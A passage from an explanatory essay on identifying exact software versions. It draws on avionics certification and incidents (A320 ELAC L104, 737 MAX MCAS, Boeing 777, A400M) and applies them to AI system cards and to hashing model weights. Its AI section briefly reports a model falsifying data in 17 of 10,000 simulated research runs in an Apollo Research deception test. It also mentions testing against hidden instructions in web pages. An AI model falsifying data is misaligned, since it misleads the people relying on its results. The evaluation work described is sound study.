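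3. *Decide whether to modify the program.* If the program stays the same, the original approval can serve as the basis for the new installation.
4. *Analyse any changes.* The developer carries out a change impact analysis and determines whether any new or modified tools need qualification.
5. *Choose the edition for the changes.* The developer may continue with DO-178A if it has maintained the plans, processes and environment and does not intend to claim that the software satisfies DO-178C. If it uses certain newer techniques, such as object-oriented programming, the FAA must also have accepted its processes for them on an earlier project. Otherwise, it updates its processes and makes the changes under DO-178C.

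The older order was stricter at step 2. It treated Level 2 software as equivalent to Level C and accepted it for Level B only after an additional analysis. The current circular drops that restriction for DO-178A software. For "essential" software under the original DO-178, it still requires the authority to have already accepted the software for Level B.

A developer who updates its processes in step 5 may declare the whole program equivalent to DO-178C, including the parts it has not changed. "Equivalent" does not mean that someone has reviewed and tested every old routine again under the new edition.

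Even an unchanged program may need new evidence if its use changes. The FAA's example in the older order was an air data computer that moved from piston aircraft flying below 14,500 feet to a corporate jet flying at 50,000 feet. In a standard atmosphere, the air pressure at 50,000 feet is about a fifth of that at 14,500 feet. The binary and its check value would be identical, but the program would receive pressures that the original tests might not have covered. The FAA expected the developer to assess such software under DO-178B, then the current edition.

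Another deleted chapter set conditions for reusing individual records, such as requirements or test results, on a later project. The records had to be unchanged, and the new software level could be no higher than the old one. The software had to run on the same type of computer, with inputs of an equivalent type and range, and do the same job. The applicant also had to run equivalent integration tests. These conditions are still useful for checking claims that old test results apply to a new product.

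### How an analysis can miss effects

Trace links show only the connections that someone recorded. If the autopilot's record of rejected readings uses the same block of memory as another function, there may be no link between their requirements. The analyses of data flow, control flow and timing can reveal such unrecorded connections because engineers examine the program itself as well as its documents. Developers also rerun some tests of unchanged functions, known as *regression tests*, in case the analysis was wrong, but these help only if they cover the affected behaviour.

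Aircraft manufacturers have similar trouble with changes to whole aircraft. In 2024, the FAA set up the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (CPR ARC) to consider reforms to the rules for changed products. The committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) says that setting the boundaries of the affected areas has historically been among the most contentious parts of the process. If a team draws them too narrowly, it may discover indirect effects late and have to extend its work, with severe delays and extra costs. The committee was judging aircraft changes in general, not measuring how often software engineers miss an effect.

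The committee recommended that applicants sort every component, function or characteristic into one of four categories:

- *Directly affected:* the applicant intends to change it.
- *Indirectly affected:* it stays the same, but the conditions it experiences change.
- *Undetermined:* nobody knows yet whether the change affects it.
- *Unaffected:* its conditions stay the same, so the original evidence still applies.

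Applicants would have to resolve every undetermined case before completing the certification plan. If an investigation was inconclusive or never done, they would treat the item as affected. In the autopilot, the speed control is indirectly affected because the filter delays its input. A function that shares a processor with the filter might be undetermined until someone analyses the timing. This approach would stop a team from assuming that an undetermined item is unaffected, but it would not uncover a connection nobody had thought of.

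The committee also recommended that an affected area still count as affected even when old data covers the change. Suppose the supplier once tested the speed control with twice as much delay as the filter adds, and it worked well. Those results might be all the evidence the supplier needs, but it should still list the speed control as affected and explain why the old tests cover the new conditions, so that a reviewer can check the argument.

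Small changes can also accumulate. If three successive changes each add 0.3 milliseconds to the autopilot's original 17.2, the margin falls from 14 per cent to 12.5, then 11, then 9.5. No single change looks serious, but the third triggers the old warning sign because the sign depends on the time remaining, not the size of the latest change. A gradual change in behaviour, such as several filters that each delay a signal a little, may have no such running total.

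The FAA considers earlier changes when it decides whether an aircraft change is *significant*, a classification separate from major and minor. If a change is significant, the changed and affected areas generally have to meet the latest rules. The FAA's *AC 21.101-1B* (2016) gives the example of a 5 per cent weight increase that follows increases of 4 and 3 per cent. If the rules for the affected area have not been updated since the earlier increases, the applicant must treat the total as about 12 per cent.

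AC 00-69 has no equivalent calculation for software. It tells the developer to start from the released baseline the new software builds on, which may be only one version back. A careful developer could also occasionally use the chain of derived baselines to compare the new build with the last one it fully verified.

The classification depends on the applicant's judgement, and a minor change is usually quicker and cheaper to approve. The FAA can examine the company's procedure and reject a classification, but it relies heavily on the company's analysis. If the supplier has not noticed that the filter could make the aircraft overshoot its selected speed, the change may look harmless to the FAA too.

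The United States tightened the rules after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight control software Boeing had changed late in development. A 2020 law requires manufacturers of large aeroplanes to tell the FAA about changes that would materially alter *safety critical information* they have submitted. Such information includes the design details of autopilots and of systems that can change the flight path without a crew command. The FAA's draft policy, *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information*, did not allow any such change to be classified as minor. According to Aviation Week's *FAA Makes Progress On Required Certification Changes*, the FAA finalised a policy in late 2023 that requires manufacturers to classify changes that meet certain thresholds as major.

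The draft policy would make it harder to classify a serious autopilot change as minor. But someone still has to find the filter's effects before deciding whether it "materially" alters what the manufacturer told the FAA.

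## Cases from service: the A320, the 737 MAX, the A400M and the Boeing 777

When software contributes to an accident, investigators need to find out whether the computer held the wrong build, held the right program with some of its data missing, or held a program and data that matched the approved design exactly. In the last case, the design had a fault that nobody found during certification. Part numbers and check values mainly protect against the wrong build.

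The A320, the 737 MAX and the Boeing 777 carried approved software that had faults, while an Airbus A400M took off without some of its engine data. As far as the public evidence shows, a wrong build was not the problem in any of these cases. Exact identification could not have revealed the software faults, but it was useful afterwards, when the authorities had to find every affected aircraft and specify what to install instead.

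### The pitch-down on JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose suddenly dropped. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the official record republished by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

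The A320 has two *elevator aileron computers*, or ELACs, which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. According to the BEA notice, the pitch-down probably occurred during a switchover between ELACs. JetBlue's maintenance report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, identified ELAC 2 as the cause based on the flight data. Mechanics replaced the unit, and the system passed its checks. But if the fault was in the software, a replacement unit with the same software would have had it too.

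Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus warned operators in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) that one type of computer, the ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier ELAC B software did not have the problem, and neither did any software for a different type of computer, the ELAC E. An order that named only "the A320" or "the ELAC B" would therefore have covered many aircraft that were not at risk.

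### How an update can make software sensitive to radiation

A high-energy particle that hits a chip can flip a bit in its memory from 0 to 1 or back. Suppose a program stores an angle limit of 5 degrees as 00000101. If the first bit flips, the stored number becomes 10000101, which is 133. The chip isn't damaged, and the next value written to the same place will be stored correctly.

Daniels (2026), who helped write DO-178C, explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* how designers deal with bit flips caused by radiation. Radiation-resistant chips exist, but airliners don't use them because they are bigger, heavier and slower than ordinary ones. Many airborne computers have memory that corrects its own errors, but this does not protect data inside the processor. The main defence is to have several channels do the same calculation and compare their results, so that a bit flip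 in one channel has no effect.

Software can add further protection. For the Airbus A380's landing gear, Daniels and his colleagues kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted. If one copy no longer agreed with the other two, the program restored it.

An update can weaken these defences without changing the hardware. Suppose it adds a stored flag and a routine that moves the elevator whenever that flag is 1. A single bit flip could then move the elevator. Ladkin (2025) suggested this kind of mechanism two days after the alert, in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a message to a system safety mailing list. He also thought the hardware might be different.

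Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function whose results the other channels did not check and whose data had too little protection. He calls this a guess. If he is right, the analysis of the change needed to cover both what the new function would do with correct data and which of its stored values could cause harm if they were wrong. A ground test of the function would probably not have revealed the problem unless the testers deliberately corrupted its data.

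It is also unclear who wrote the code. Thales, which makes the ELAC, told Reuters that the function depended on software outside its responsibility, according to another message in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*.

### What the investigation has found

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads the investigation and released a preliminary report on 29 January 2026, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. The ELACs went to Thales in France, where experts examined them with NTSB investigators present. The NTSB reported that Airbus had identified "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor.

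The investigators also sent components other than the ELACs to their manufacturers for testing. Germany later joined the investigation, with Northrop Grumman LITEF, which makes navigation sensors, as its adviser. In May 2026, Daniels said the investigation was still open.

EASA's descriptions of the cause differ in confidence. In an undated notice about its directives, it refers to "a susceptibility introduced by a software update" that appeared on the JetBlue flight. In the directives, it calls an ELAC malfunction only a possible contributing factor. The evidence for a weakness in L104 seems good, since Airbus is unlikely to have disrupted thousands of aircraft without it. It is harder to establish whether radiation caused this pitch-down, because a flipped bit may leave no trace once the computer has overwritten it.

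### Why Airbus introduced L104

Airbus developed L104 to make the aircraft safer. The company's *Digest of available enhancements* (2024), a list of improvements for airlines to consider, presents L104 as a way to reduce the risk that pilots lose control in flight.

The A320's flight computers normally stop the pilots from pitching the nose up far enough to stall the wings. After certain failures, the aircraft switches to a backup mode called *alternate law*, which lacks some of the normal protections. L104 added a limit on nose-up pitch in this mode, which delays a stall if a pilot keeps pulling back on the sidestick. It also kept other protections available after certain double failures, such as the loss of both yaw dampers.

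Going back to L103+, the previous version, therefore removed a protection against one of the main causes of fatal accidents. Airbus and the authorities had to weigh that protection, which matters only after other failures, against a fault that could occur on a normal flight.

Airbus left L104 out of the next edition of its list, the *Digest of available enhancements* (2026). But Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), published in the same month, still recommends the pitch limit to airlines and says 20 per cent of A320-family aircraft are equipped with it. Some aircraft could keep L104 because the order to remove it did not cover them.

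### Which aircraft had to change

EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) made the change compulsory on the day of the alert. From the end of 29 November, an affected aircraft could not fly until its airline had replaced or modified the ELACs. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to a place where mechanics could do the work.

The software version alone did not determine whether an aircraft was affected. The alert listed combinations of L104 and features of the airframe:

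| Aircraft with an ELAC B running L104 | On the list? |
|---|---|
| A319neo, A320neo and A321neo, which have newer engines | Yes |
| Older A319, A320 and A321 with *sharklets* (tall, upturned wingtips) | Yes |
| Older A319 and A320 with small wingtip fences and the load alleviation function switched on | Yes |
| Other older aircraft | No |

The *load alleviation function* reduces the forces on the wings, and airlines have it switched on through the wiring of a connector. Airbus did not explain in the alert why it chose these combinations. A plausible reason is that the worst case involved structural overload, and both the wingtips and this function affect wing loads.

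Two older A320s could thus have the same computers and software, but only one would have to change before its next flight. EASA called the listed aircraft Group 1 and all others Group 2. It also prohibited airlines from turning a Group 2 aircraft into a Group 1 aircraft, so an airline could not, for example, simply add sharklets to an older A320 that still had L104.

An airline needed accurate records of software, wingtips and wiring options to count its Group 1 aircraft. American Airlines first put its number at about 340, then reduced it to 209 after Airbus clarified the list, according to ch-aviation (2025). Turkish Airlines had eight affected aircraft out of 177. In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the published version of its emergency order, the FAA counted 2,007 US-registered aircraft subject to the order, about 550 of them in Group 1.

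Airlines can automate part of this record-keeping. In its 2024 digest, Airbus offered an updated maintenance computer for the A320 that sends a report of the installed avionics every 10 to 400 flights. An airline could use these reports to list which aircraft have L104, though it would still have to match that list with its airframe records.

### How mechanics changed the software

Some ELACs can take new software while they remain in the aircraft, if the aircraft has the necessary loading equipment. For these, the Airbus alert set out the following steps:

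1. Read the part number of both ELACs through the aircraft's identification function. The number 3945129118 means that the unit has L104.
2. Open circuit breaker 15CE2, secure it and attach a tag.
3. Load software 3945120117, which is L103+, into ELAC 1.
4. Read the identification of ELAC 1 again and make sure that the software number is 3945120117.
5. Close circuit breaker 15CE2 and open 15CE1.
6. Load the same software into ELAC 2, check its number in the same way, and close 15CE1.

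On other aircraft, the mechanics had to remove both computers and install units that already contained L103+. The part numbers were:

| Item | With L104 | With L103+ |
|---|---|---|
| ELAC B that can take new software in the aircraft | 3945129118 | 3945129117 |
| ELAC B that cannot | 3945128224 | 3945128223 |
| The L103+ software on its own | – | 3945120117 |

For each type of unit, the numbers for L104 and L103+ differ only in the last digit, and the numbers for an L103+ unit and for the software alone differ only in one digit in the middle. A mechanic relying on memory could confuse them, which is a good reason to give the full number at each step.

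Once the order took effect, L104 was the wrong build for a Group 1 aircraft, even though it had been approved the day before. Reading the number a second time, in steps 4 and 6, would reveal a failed load or a wrong file, but not faults in L103+ itself. To check for those, the authorities had to rely on Airbus's analysis and the older version's record.

Airbus's parts catalogue restricted which units could replace one another, and some of these restrictions conflicted with the alert. Airbus told operators to disregard the conflicting restrictions until it could amend the catalogue, within about a week. Such restrictions normally protect an aircraft from incompatible parts, so it was important to name the exact pages to which the exception applied.

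The change was quick for most aircraft. The FAA estimated three hours of work for each, at a labour cost of $255. But the order applied to some 6,000 aircraft, about 60 per cent of the A320-family fleet in service, and about 1,000 of the oldest needed different hardware, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). Many airlines did the work overnight with few cancellations, but Avianca, with about 70 per cent of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets for travel over the following days. On 1 December, Airbus (2025) said that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work.

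Exact identification helped a great deal after the pitch-down, though it did not prevent it, because JetBlue's aircraft had the approved software. Without reliable part numbers and airframe records, the authorities might have had to ground the entire fleet while mechanics checked what each aircraft had installed.

### The revised directive of July 2026

EASA's first directive defined an affected unit simply as "ELAC B L104" and told airlines to "replace or modify" it with a serviceable one. The wording puzzled Ladkin because it seemed to refer to hardware, and he could not tell whether airlines had to change the computer or only its program. The directive referred mechanics to the Airbus alert, which contained the answer, but someone who read only the directive might have misunderstood what was wrong.

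In July 2026, EASA replaced the earlier directive with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). The new directive identifies affected units by the two part numbers for L104, so it is now clear which computers it covers. It also assigns aircraft to Group 1 based on their configuration on 29 November 2025. An aircraft therefore stays in the group after its airline removes L104, and the ban on reinstalling L104 still applies.

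EASA also widened the definition of a serviceable unit beyond the two L103+ part numbers. It now includes any later ELAC that is not on the affected list, if Airbus's instructions allow its installation. Under the old definition, a corrected successor to L104 would have needed a new directive or a special approval. But EASA no longer lists every acceptable part number, so an airline also has to consult Airbus's current instructions.

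The directive gave airlines seven days to amend their flight manuals, because pilots need to know which protections their aircraft has. One of the documents it cites for this has a revision dated 2 December 2026, almost five months after the directive. This must be an error for 2025. The document's number and revision still identify it, which is a reason not to rely on dates alone.

### Malaysia Airlines flight 124: a fault that needed two failures

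On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur was climbing through about 38,000 feet when its instruments warned that it was flying both too slowly and too fast. The aircraft pitched up and climbed to about 41,000 feet while its speed fell to 158 knots, and the stall warning sounded. The crew regained control and returned to Perth, and nobody was hurt.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the event to a unit that measures the aircraft's motion and supplies the results to the flight computers and the autopilot. The unit contained several accelerometers so that it could keep working if one failed. One had failed in 2001, and the software had correctly stopped using it. The unit stayed in service, as its design allowed. When a second accelerometer failed in 2005, a software fault caused the unit to use the first failed accelerometer again and send false acceleration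 data to other aircraft systems.

The Boeing 777 fault was always present but had no effect until two sensors failed in a particular order, four years apart. The Australian investigators found that the certification tests depended on the original design requirements. Those requirements did not include this combination of failures, so nobody had tested it. All the test results could be correct and belong to exactly the right build without revealing the fault.

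The FAA issued an emergency order that same month requiring airlines to install a specified version of the unit's software on every 777. The order replaced one from earlier that year about the same software. Airlines also had to add instructions to the flight manual about possible heading errors, presumably because the specified version had less serious faults. As with the A320, identifying the software version helped correct the fleet but could not have prevented the event. Mechanics had no dangerous symptoms to look for on the other 777s, so the version number was the only practical way to find those at risk.

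### The 737 MAX: a safety assessment that fell behind the design

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control software, repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading of the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

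Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees, and only when the aircraft's angle of attack and acceleration were both high. In 2016, late in development, Boeing extended the function to low speeds. MCAS could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far, and it no longer required high acceleration, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

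Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reviewed the 737 MAX's certification in 2019. They found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as MCAS changed, and that the documents it gave the FAA never covered MCAS as a whole. Information about MCAS was spread among different groups at the FAA, which made its importance hard to recognise.

The aircraft that crashed carried the approved flight control software, so checking the software's part number before departure would have made no difference. A stricter link between evidence and design could have helped earlier. If each safety assessment had stated which version of MCAS it covered, a reviewer could have noticed that an analysis of a 0.6-degree movement did not apply to one of 2.5 degrees. Someone would still have had to make that comparison and insist on a new assessment.

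#### An alert that worked only with an optional display

The MAX had a second software fault. Boeing's requirements called for an "AOA DISAGREE" warning on every aircraft when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. But in the display software the supplier delivered, the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator. Investigators for the US House of Representatives estimated that the warning did not work on about 80 per cent of the MAX fleet.

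Boeing discovered in 2017, a few months after the first deliveries, that the warning was missing. It judged that this did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a later update. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

In Indonesia, one of the aircraft's sensors read about 21 degrees too high. Investigators there listed the missing warning as a contributing factor. Without it, the crew of the previous flight could not report that the sensors disagreed, and the mechanics lacked a clue that might have led them to the faulty one.

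The warning could work on one aircraft and fail on another with the same display software, depending on whether the airline had bought a particular option. Anyone tracing the fault therefore needed a record of the option as well as the software version. Boeing knew about the unresolved fault, so the greater failure was in how the company assessed and reported it.

#### The order that allowed the MAX to fly again

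The MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months. In November 2020, the FAA issued a directive that set the conditions for its return. Airlines had to install version P12.1.2 of the flight control software in both flight control computers and verify the part number in each. If a computer did not show the approved number, the airline had to correct this before the aircraft could fly.

The new version compares both sensors, disables MCAS if they disagree too much, and limits it to one activation per event. Airlines also had to install new display software so that the warning no longer depended on the optional indicator.

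The part number let mechanics confirm that an aircraft had the corrected program. The directive also required changes to the wiring and the flight manual, a test of the angle-of-attack sensors, and a flight without passengers. A MAX with the right software could still have a badly calibrated sensor, which was how the accident in Indonesia began.

### The A400M: engine computers without their calibration data

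On 9 May 2015, a new Airbus A400M military transport took off from Seville on its first test flight before delivery to Turkey. Soon afterwards, three of its four engines stopped responding normally to the power levers and stayed at high power. When the crew moved the levers to idle, the power fell, and they could not raise it again. The aircraft crashed near the airport, and four of the six people on board died.

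Each engine has a control computer that must measure *torque*, the twisting force on the shaft that drives the propeller. Sensors and engines vary slightly, so the computer uses calibration data for its own engine to convert the sensor's signal into a torque. A signal of 40 units might, for example, mean 8,000 newton-metres on one engine and 8,200 on another. Without the calibration data, the computer cannot convert the signal into a torque.

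Reuters reported a month after the crash that someone had accidentally erased these data on three engines while installing software. It also reported that the pilots would have received no warning until the aircraft was about 400 feet above the ground. An Airbus executive said that the aircraft had no structural defect but that there had been a serious quality problem in final assembly.

Running the correct program without its data was therefore as dangerous as running the wrong one. These parameter data item files differ from engine to engine, so the configuration index can't show what each one should contain, and the factory has to check that every computer has the complete table for its own engine.

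The computer could also do part of this check by blocking engine start without a complete table, so that mechanics would discover the omission on the ground. The factory would still need to compare serial numbers, because the computer's check would not detect a complete table from another engine.

The A400M can fly after losing an engine, but that protection relies on engines failing independently. In the Seville crash, the same mistake affected three engines at once. Ten days later, Airbus told operators to check the control computers on every engine before the next flight, and to do further checks whenever they replaced an engine or one of its computers.

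## How AI evaluation reports identify the model tested

When Airbus withdrew software version L104, a mechanic could check whether an A320 was affected by reading a part number from its computer. People who use an AI model usually can't make a similar check, because the model runs on the developer's machines and they see only its name. Evidence about the model comes from the developer's *system card*, a published report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, and from reports by outside evaluators. These usually identify the tested model by name and date, sometimes with a short description such as "near-final".

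### When one name covers several models

OpenAI kept the name GPT-6 Luna when it updated the model in the autumn of 2026. It first covered Luna on 22 September, in an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes a related model. On 7 October it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a separate card for an update of Luna and a third model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists an addendum for a Luna update of 29 October. If an evaluator reports a result for "GPT-6 Luna" without a date, a reader can't tell which version was tested.

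Developers can avoid this with dated names. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's customers could ask for gpt-4o-2024-05-13 or gpt-4o-2024-08-06, while plain gpt-4o referred to whichever version OpenAI preferred. A dated name works much like a part number, except that customers have to trust the developer not to change the model behind it. System cards do not always use dated names. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) refers to the models as gpt-5.2-instant and gpt-5.2-thinking.

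One system card can also cover two models with different risk ratings. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra as High for AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research) but did not give Sol that rating. A claim about "GPT-6.2" could therefore be true of only one of the two models.

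One model can also be released under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations for the previous version on Mythos 5.1. Such results are good evidence of what the shared weights can do, but they do not measure how often Fable's extra safeguards activate.

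Evaluators testing Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, sometimes got answers from the older Claude Opus 4.8, which took over when safeguards flagged a prompt. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that the tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. Evaluators who used Anthropic's API got a refusal for flagged prompts, and could either count it as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

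Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks and the safeguards flag 50 of them. Fable solves 855 of the other 950, and Opus solves 30 of the 50. An evaluator could then report any of three scores:

- 90 per cent, for the tasks that Fable answered;
- 88.5 per cent, for Fable with Opus as a fallback;
- 85.5 per cent, if refusals count as failures.

All three are legitimate, but only the first is a score for Fable's weights alone. It leaves out the flagged tasks, which may have been harder than the rest. The second describes a combination of two models. DO-178C requires a combination of items that makes up a product to have its own identifier, and the same rule would help in AI evaluation reports.

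### Which version the evaluators tested

Outside evaluators often have to work before a model is finished, because the developer wants their results in time for the release. The GPT-6 Astra card covers tests on several versions:

| Test | Version, as the card describes it | How it may differ from the released product |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: deception and sabotage | "near-final, representative version" | Some later change to the model, not described |
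| Gray Swan: hidden instructions in web pages and files | "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" | Unclear, though safeguards were on |
| OpenAI: harmful requests | The model without system-level safeguards | Users get the safeguards as well |
| OpenAI: the most dangerous biological abilities | Astra and a "helpful-only" version | The helpful-only version is not meant to refuse |
| OpenAI: scores of older models, for comparison | The latest versions of those models | May not match the versions in the older cards |

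None of these descriptions includes a checkpoint number or a hash. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested "a checkpoint", but a reader can't tell how much more training followed or what that training was for.

How much the difference between the tested and released versions matters depends on what is being measured. A few days of extra refusal training are unlikely to remove a model's knowledge of virology, so a near-final version is probably good enough for a test of knowledge. The same training could easily change how the model responds to attempts to get around its safeguards. Rare behaviour is also sensitive to later training. In one simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If later training had doubled that rate, the model would still have avoided falsifying data in 99.66 per cent of runs, and nobody would have noticed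 the change without repeating the test.

The biological tests show a case where the choice of version made no difference to the conclusion. OpenAI set a threshold for each test and compared the ordinary and helpful-only versions with it:

| Test | Astra | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations in a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
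| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Neither version came close to a threshold. If one had passed and the other failed, the exact relationship between them would have mattered. For the protein test, OpenAI put the higher of the two scores in its table. That is a cautious choice for a risk assessment, but it means a column headed with one model's name can hold results from two.

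AI developers routinely change a model after a test, often because of the result. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found the GPT-6.2 models resisted attacks less well than before, and then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Such a change creates a second version of the model, so readers need to know which scores came before the change and which tests the developer repeated afterwards.

According to a summary by 4o4 AI, OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5 Pro, a more capable variant of GPT-5.5, mostly by relying on the results for GPT-5.5, with separate tests in certain cases. An aircraft manufacturer may also reuse old evidence for a new variant, but it has to explain why that evidence still applies.

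### Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. The announcement gave it a score of 1417, which put it in second place on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

The LMArena score for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came from a different model than the one users could download. Meta had entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which it had tuned to produce answers that people like. Users noticed that its answers were longer and chattier than the downloadable version's, with many emojis. LMArena tested the downloadable version a few days later, and it ranked 32nd.

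Meta had partly disclosed the difference by mentioning an "experimental chat version" in its announcement. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. LMArena then changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so people could judge the answers for themselves.

The two models had different names, so the mismatch could be discovered without a hash. As with the safety assessments for the 737 MAX, someone had to compare two identifiers and ask whether evidence about one version applied to the other. A hash would have been more useful if Meta had given both models the same name, but LMArena would still have needed the experimental model's weights to compute it, and leaderboards usually access models only through the developer's interface.

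### How to hash a model's weights

A model's weights are a long list of numbers arranged in tables. The developer could run the files containing them through SHA-256, the cryptographic hash described earlier, and publish the result. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. At 2 gigabytes a second, roughly the speed of a single modern processor core, hashing it would take about 17 minutes. Several cores working on different parts would finish sooner.

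The same weights can have different file hashes because they can be stored in many ways. A file in Safetensors, a common format, starts with a list of the tables of weights and their positions in the file, followed by the weights themselves. If an engineer saves the tables in a different order, the hash changes even though every weight is the same.

| What the engineer does | Are the weights the same? | Is the hash of the files the same? |
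|---|---|---|
| Copies the files to another computer | Yes | Yes |
| Saves them in another file format | Yes | No |
| Splits them into ten files instead of five | Yes | No |
| Joins three tables into one for faster serving | Yes | No |
| Encrypts them | Yes, after decryption | No |
| Stores 16-bit numbers in a 32-bit format that can hold them exactly | Yes | No |
| Rounds them to 8 bits to save memory | No | No |

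OpenAI encrypts its Astra checkpoints to protect them from theft. Encrypting the same file twice normally gives two different results, so the developer would have to hash the weights before encrypting them.

To get a hash that depends only on the weights, the developer needs a *canonical form*, a single agreed way of writing them out. One way would be to:

1. give every table a standard name and sort the tables by name;
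2. write down each table's name, dimensions and number format;
3. write out its numbers in a fixed order;
4. hash each table separately, then hash the list of results.

The developer has to publish these rules along with the hash, or nobody else can repeat the calculation. Hashing each table separately also lets an auditor see where two checkpoints differ. If only 12 of 900 tables have changed, for example, the later checkpoint probably came from a small, targeted training run.

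The rounded copy in the last row of the table has different weights from the original, so converting both to a canonical form would not make them match. If a developer rounds weights to the nearest 0.01, both 0.137 and 0.139 become 0.14, and the original values can't be recovered. Developers often serve such copies because they are cheaper to run. It is sensible to give the copy its own hash, record which checkpoint it came from and how it was made, and repeat enough tests to show that the earlier results still hold. Developers of airborne software do much the same after changing the compiler.

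A hash of the main weights also leaves out other files that affect the answers. An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular purpose. It can change the model's behaviour without changing the main weights or their hash, just as a new parameter data item file can change what an airborne program does. The adapter therefore needs its own hash, as does the file that defines how the model splits text into pieces.

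A mismatch between identifiers can reflect a real but unimportant change. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company documents, records a 64-digit value, apparently a SHA-256 hash, for each version of OpenAI's GPT-5 card. The value changed completely between 5 and 7 September 2026 because OpenAI had replaced a link to one article with links to three others, but the safety assessment stayed the same. Outsiders can identify each version of the web page exactly, but not the model it describes.

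### What a hash of secret weights proves

Anyone can hash the weights of an open model like Llama 4 Maverick and compare the result with a published value. If a model's weights are secret, publishing their hash is a *commitment* by the developer to a specific set of weights, which it can later show to match the hash.

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March and publishes a hash of its weights. In September the model gives someone dangerous advice, and a regulator demands the weights released in March. The regulator hashes the files it receives. If the hashes match, the developer must have handed over the original weights, because nobody knows a way to find different weights with the same hash. Without the published hash, the developer could hand over a safer checkpoint, and the regulator might never find out.

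The commitment does not show that anyone tested those weights or that the developer's servers ran them. To show both, someone has to compare hashes from the test, the release and the servers. The developer could compute all three, but then readers would have to trust the developer's results.

A reader without access to the weights can learn little from a single 64-character hash. If an outside evaluator independently computes a hash and publishes it in its own report, anyone can check whether it matches the developer's. An evaluator that can access the model only through an interface cannot do this because it has no files to hash.

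Publishing a hash also carries risks. If someone steals the weights and offers them for sale, a buyer can use the hash to check that they are genuine. Frequent updates to the hash would also reveal to competitors how often the developer changes its model. The developer can prevent both by adding a long, secret random number to the weights before hashing them. Only people who receive the number, such as a regulator, can then check the hash.

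### Signatures, bills of materials and secure hardware

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. A company that downloads the model can confirm who signed it and that no file has changed since. The signer can also record the signature in a public log, which shows when it was made. The signature covers the model's files rather than a canonical form of its weights, so someone who splits the same weights into different files has to sign them again.

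An *AI bill of materials* lists a model's parts, such as datasets, software and the model it started from, with their versions and hashes. A signature doesn't provide this information, because it shows only who vouches for the files. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, both have fields for AI models, and CycloneDX also has fields for test results. A completed AI bill of materials would look a lot like a configuration index, but its reliability depends on the person who fills it in.

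*Attested evaluation* reduces the need to trust that person. Some processors have a protected area whose memory the computer's owner can't read or change. An evaluation could use it as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test program, and both know its hash.
2. The processor loads the program into the protected area and computes the hash itself.
3. The program loads the weights, hashes them and runs the test.
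4. The processor signs a statement with the hashes of the program and the weights, and the score.
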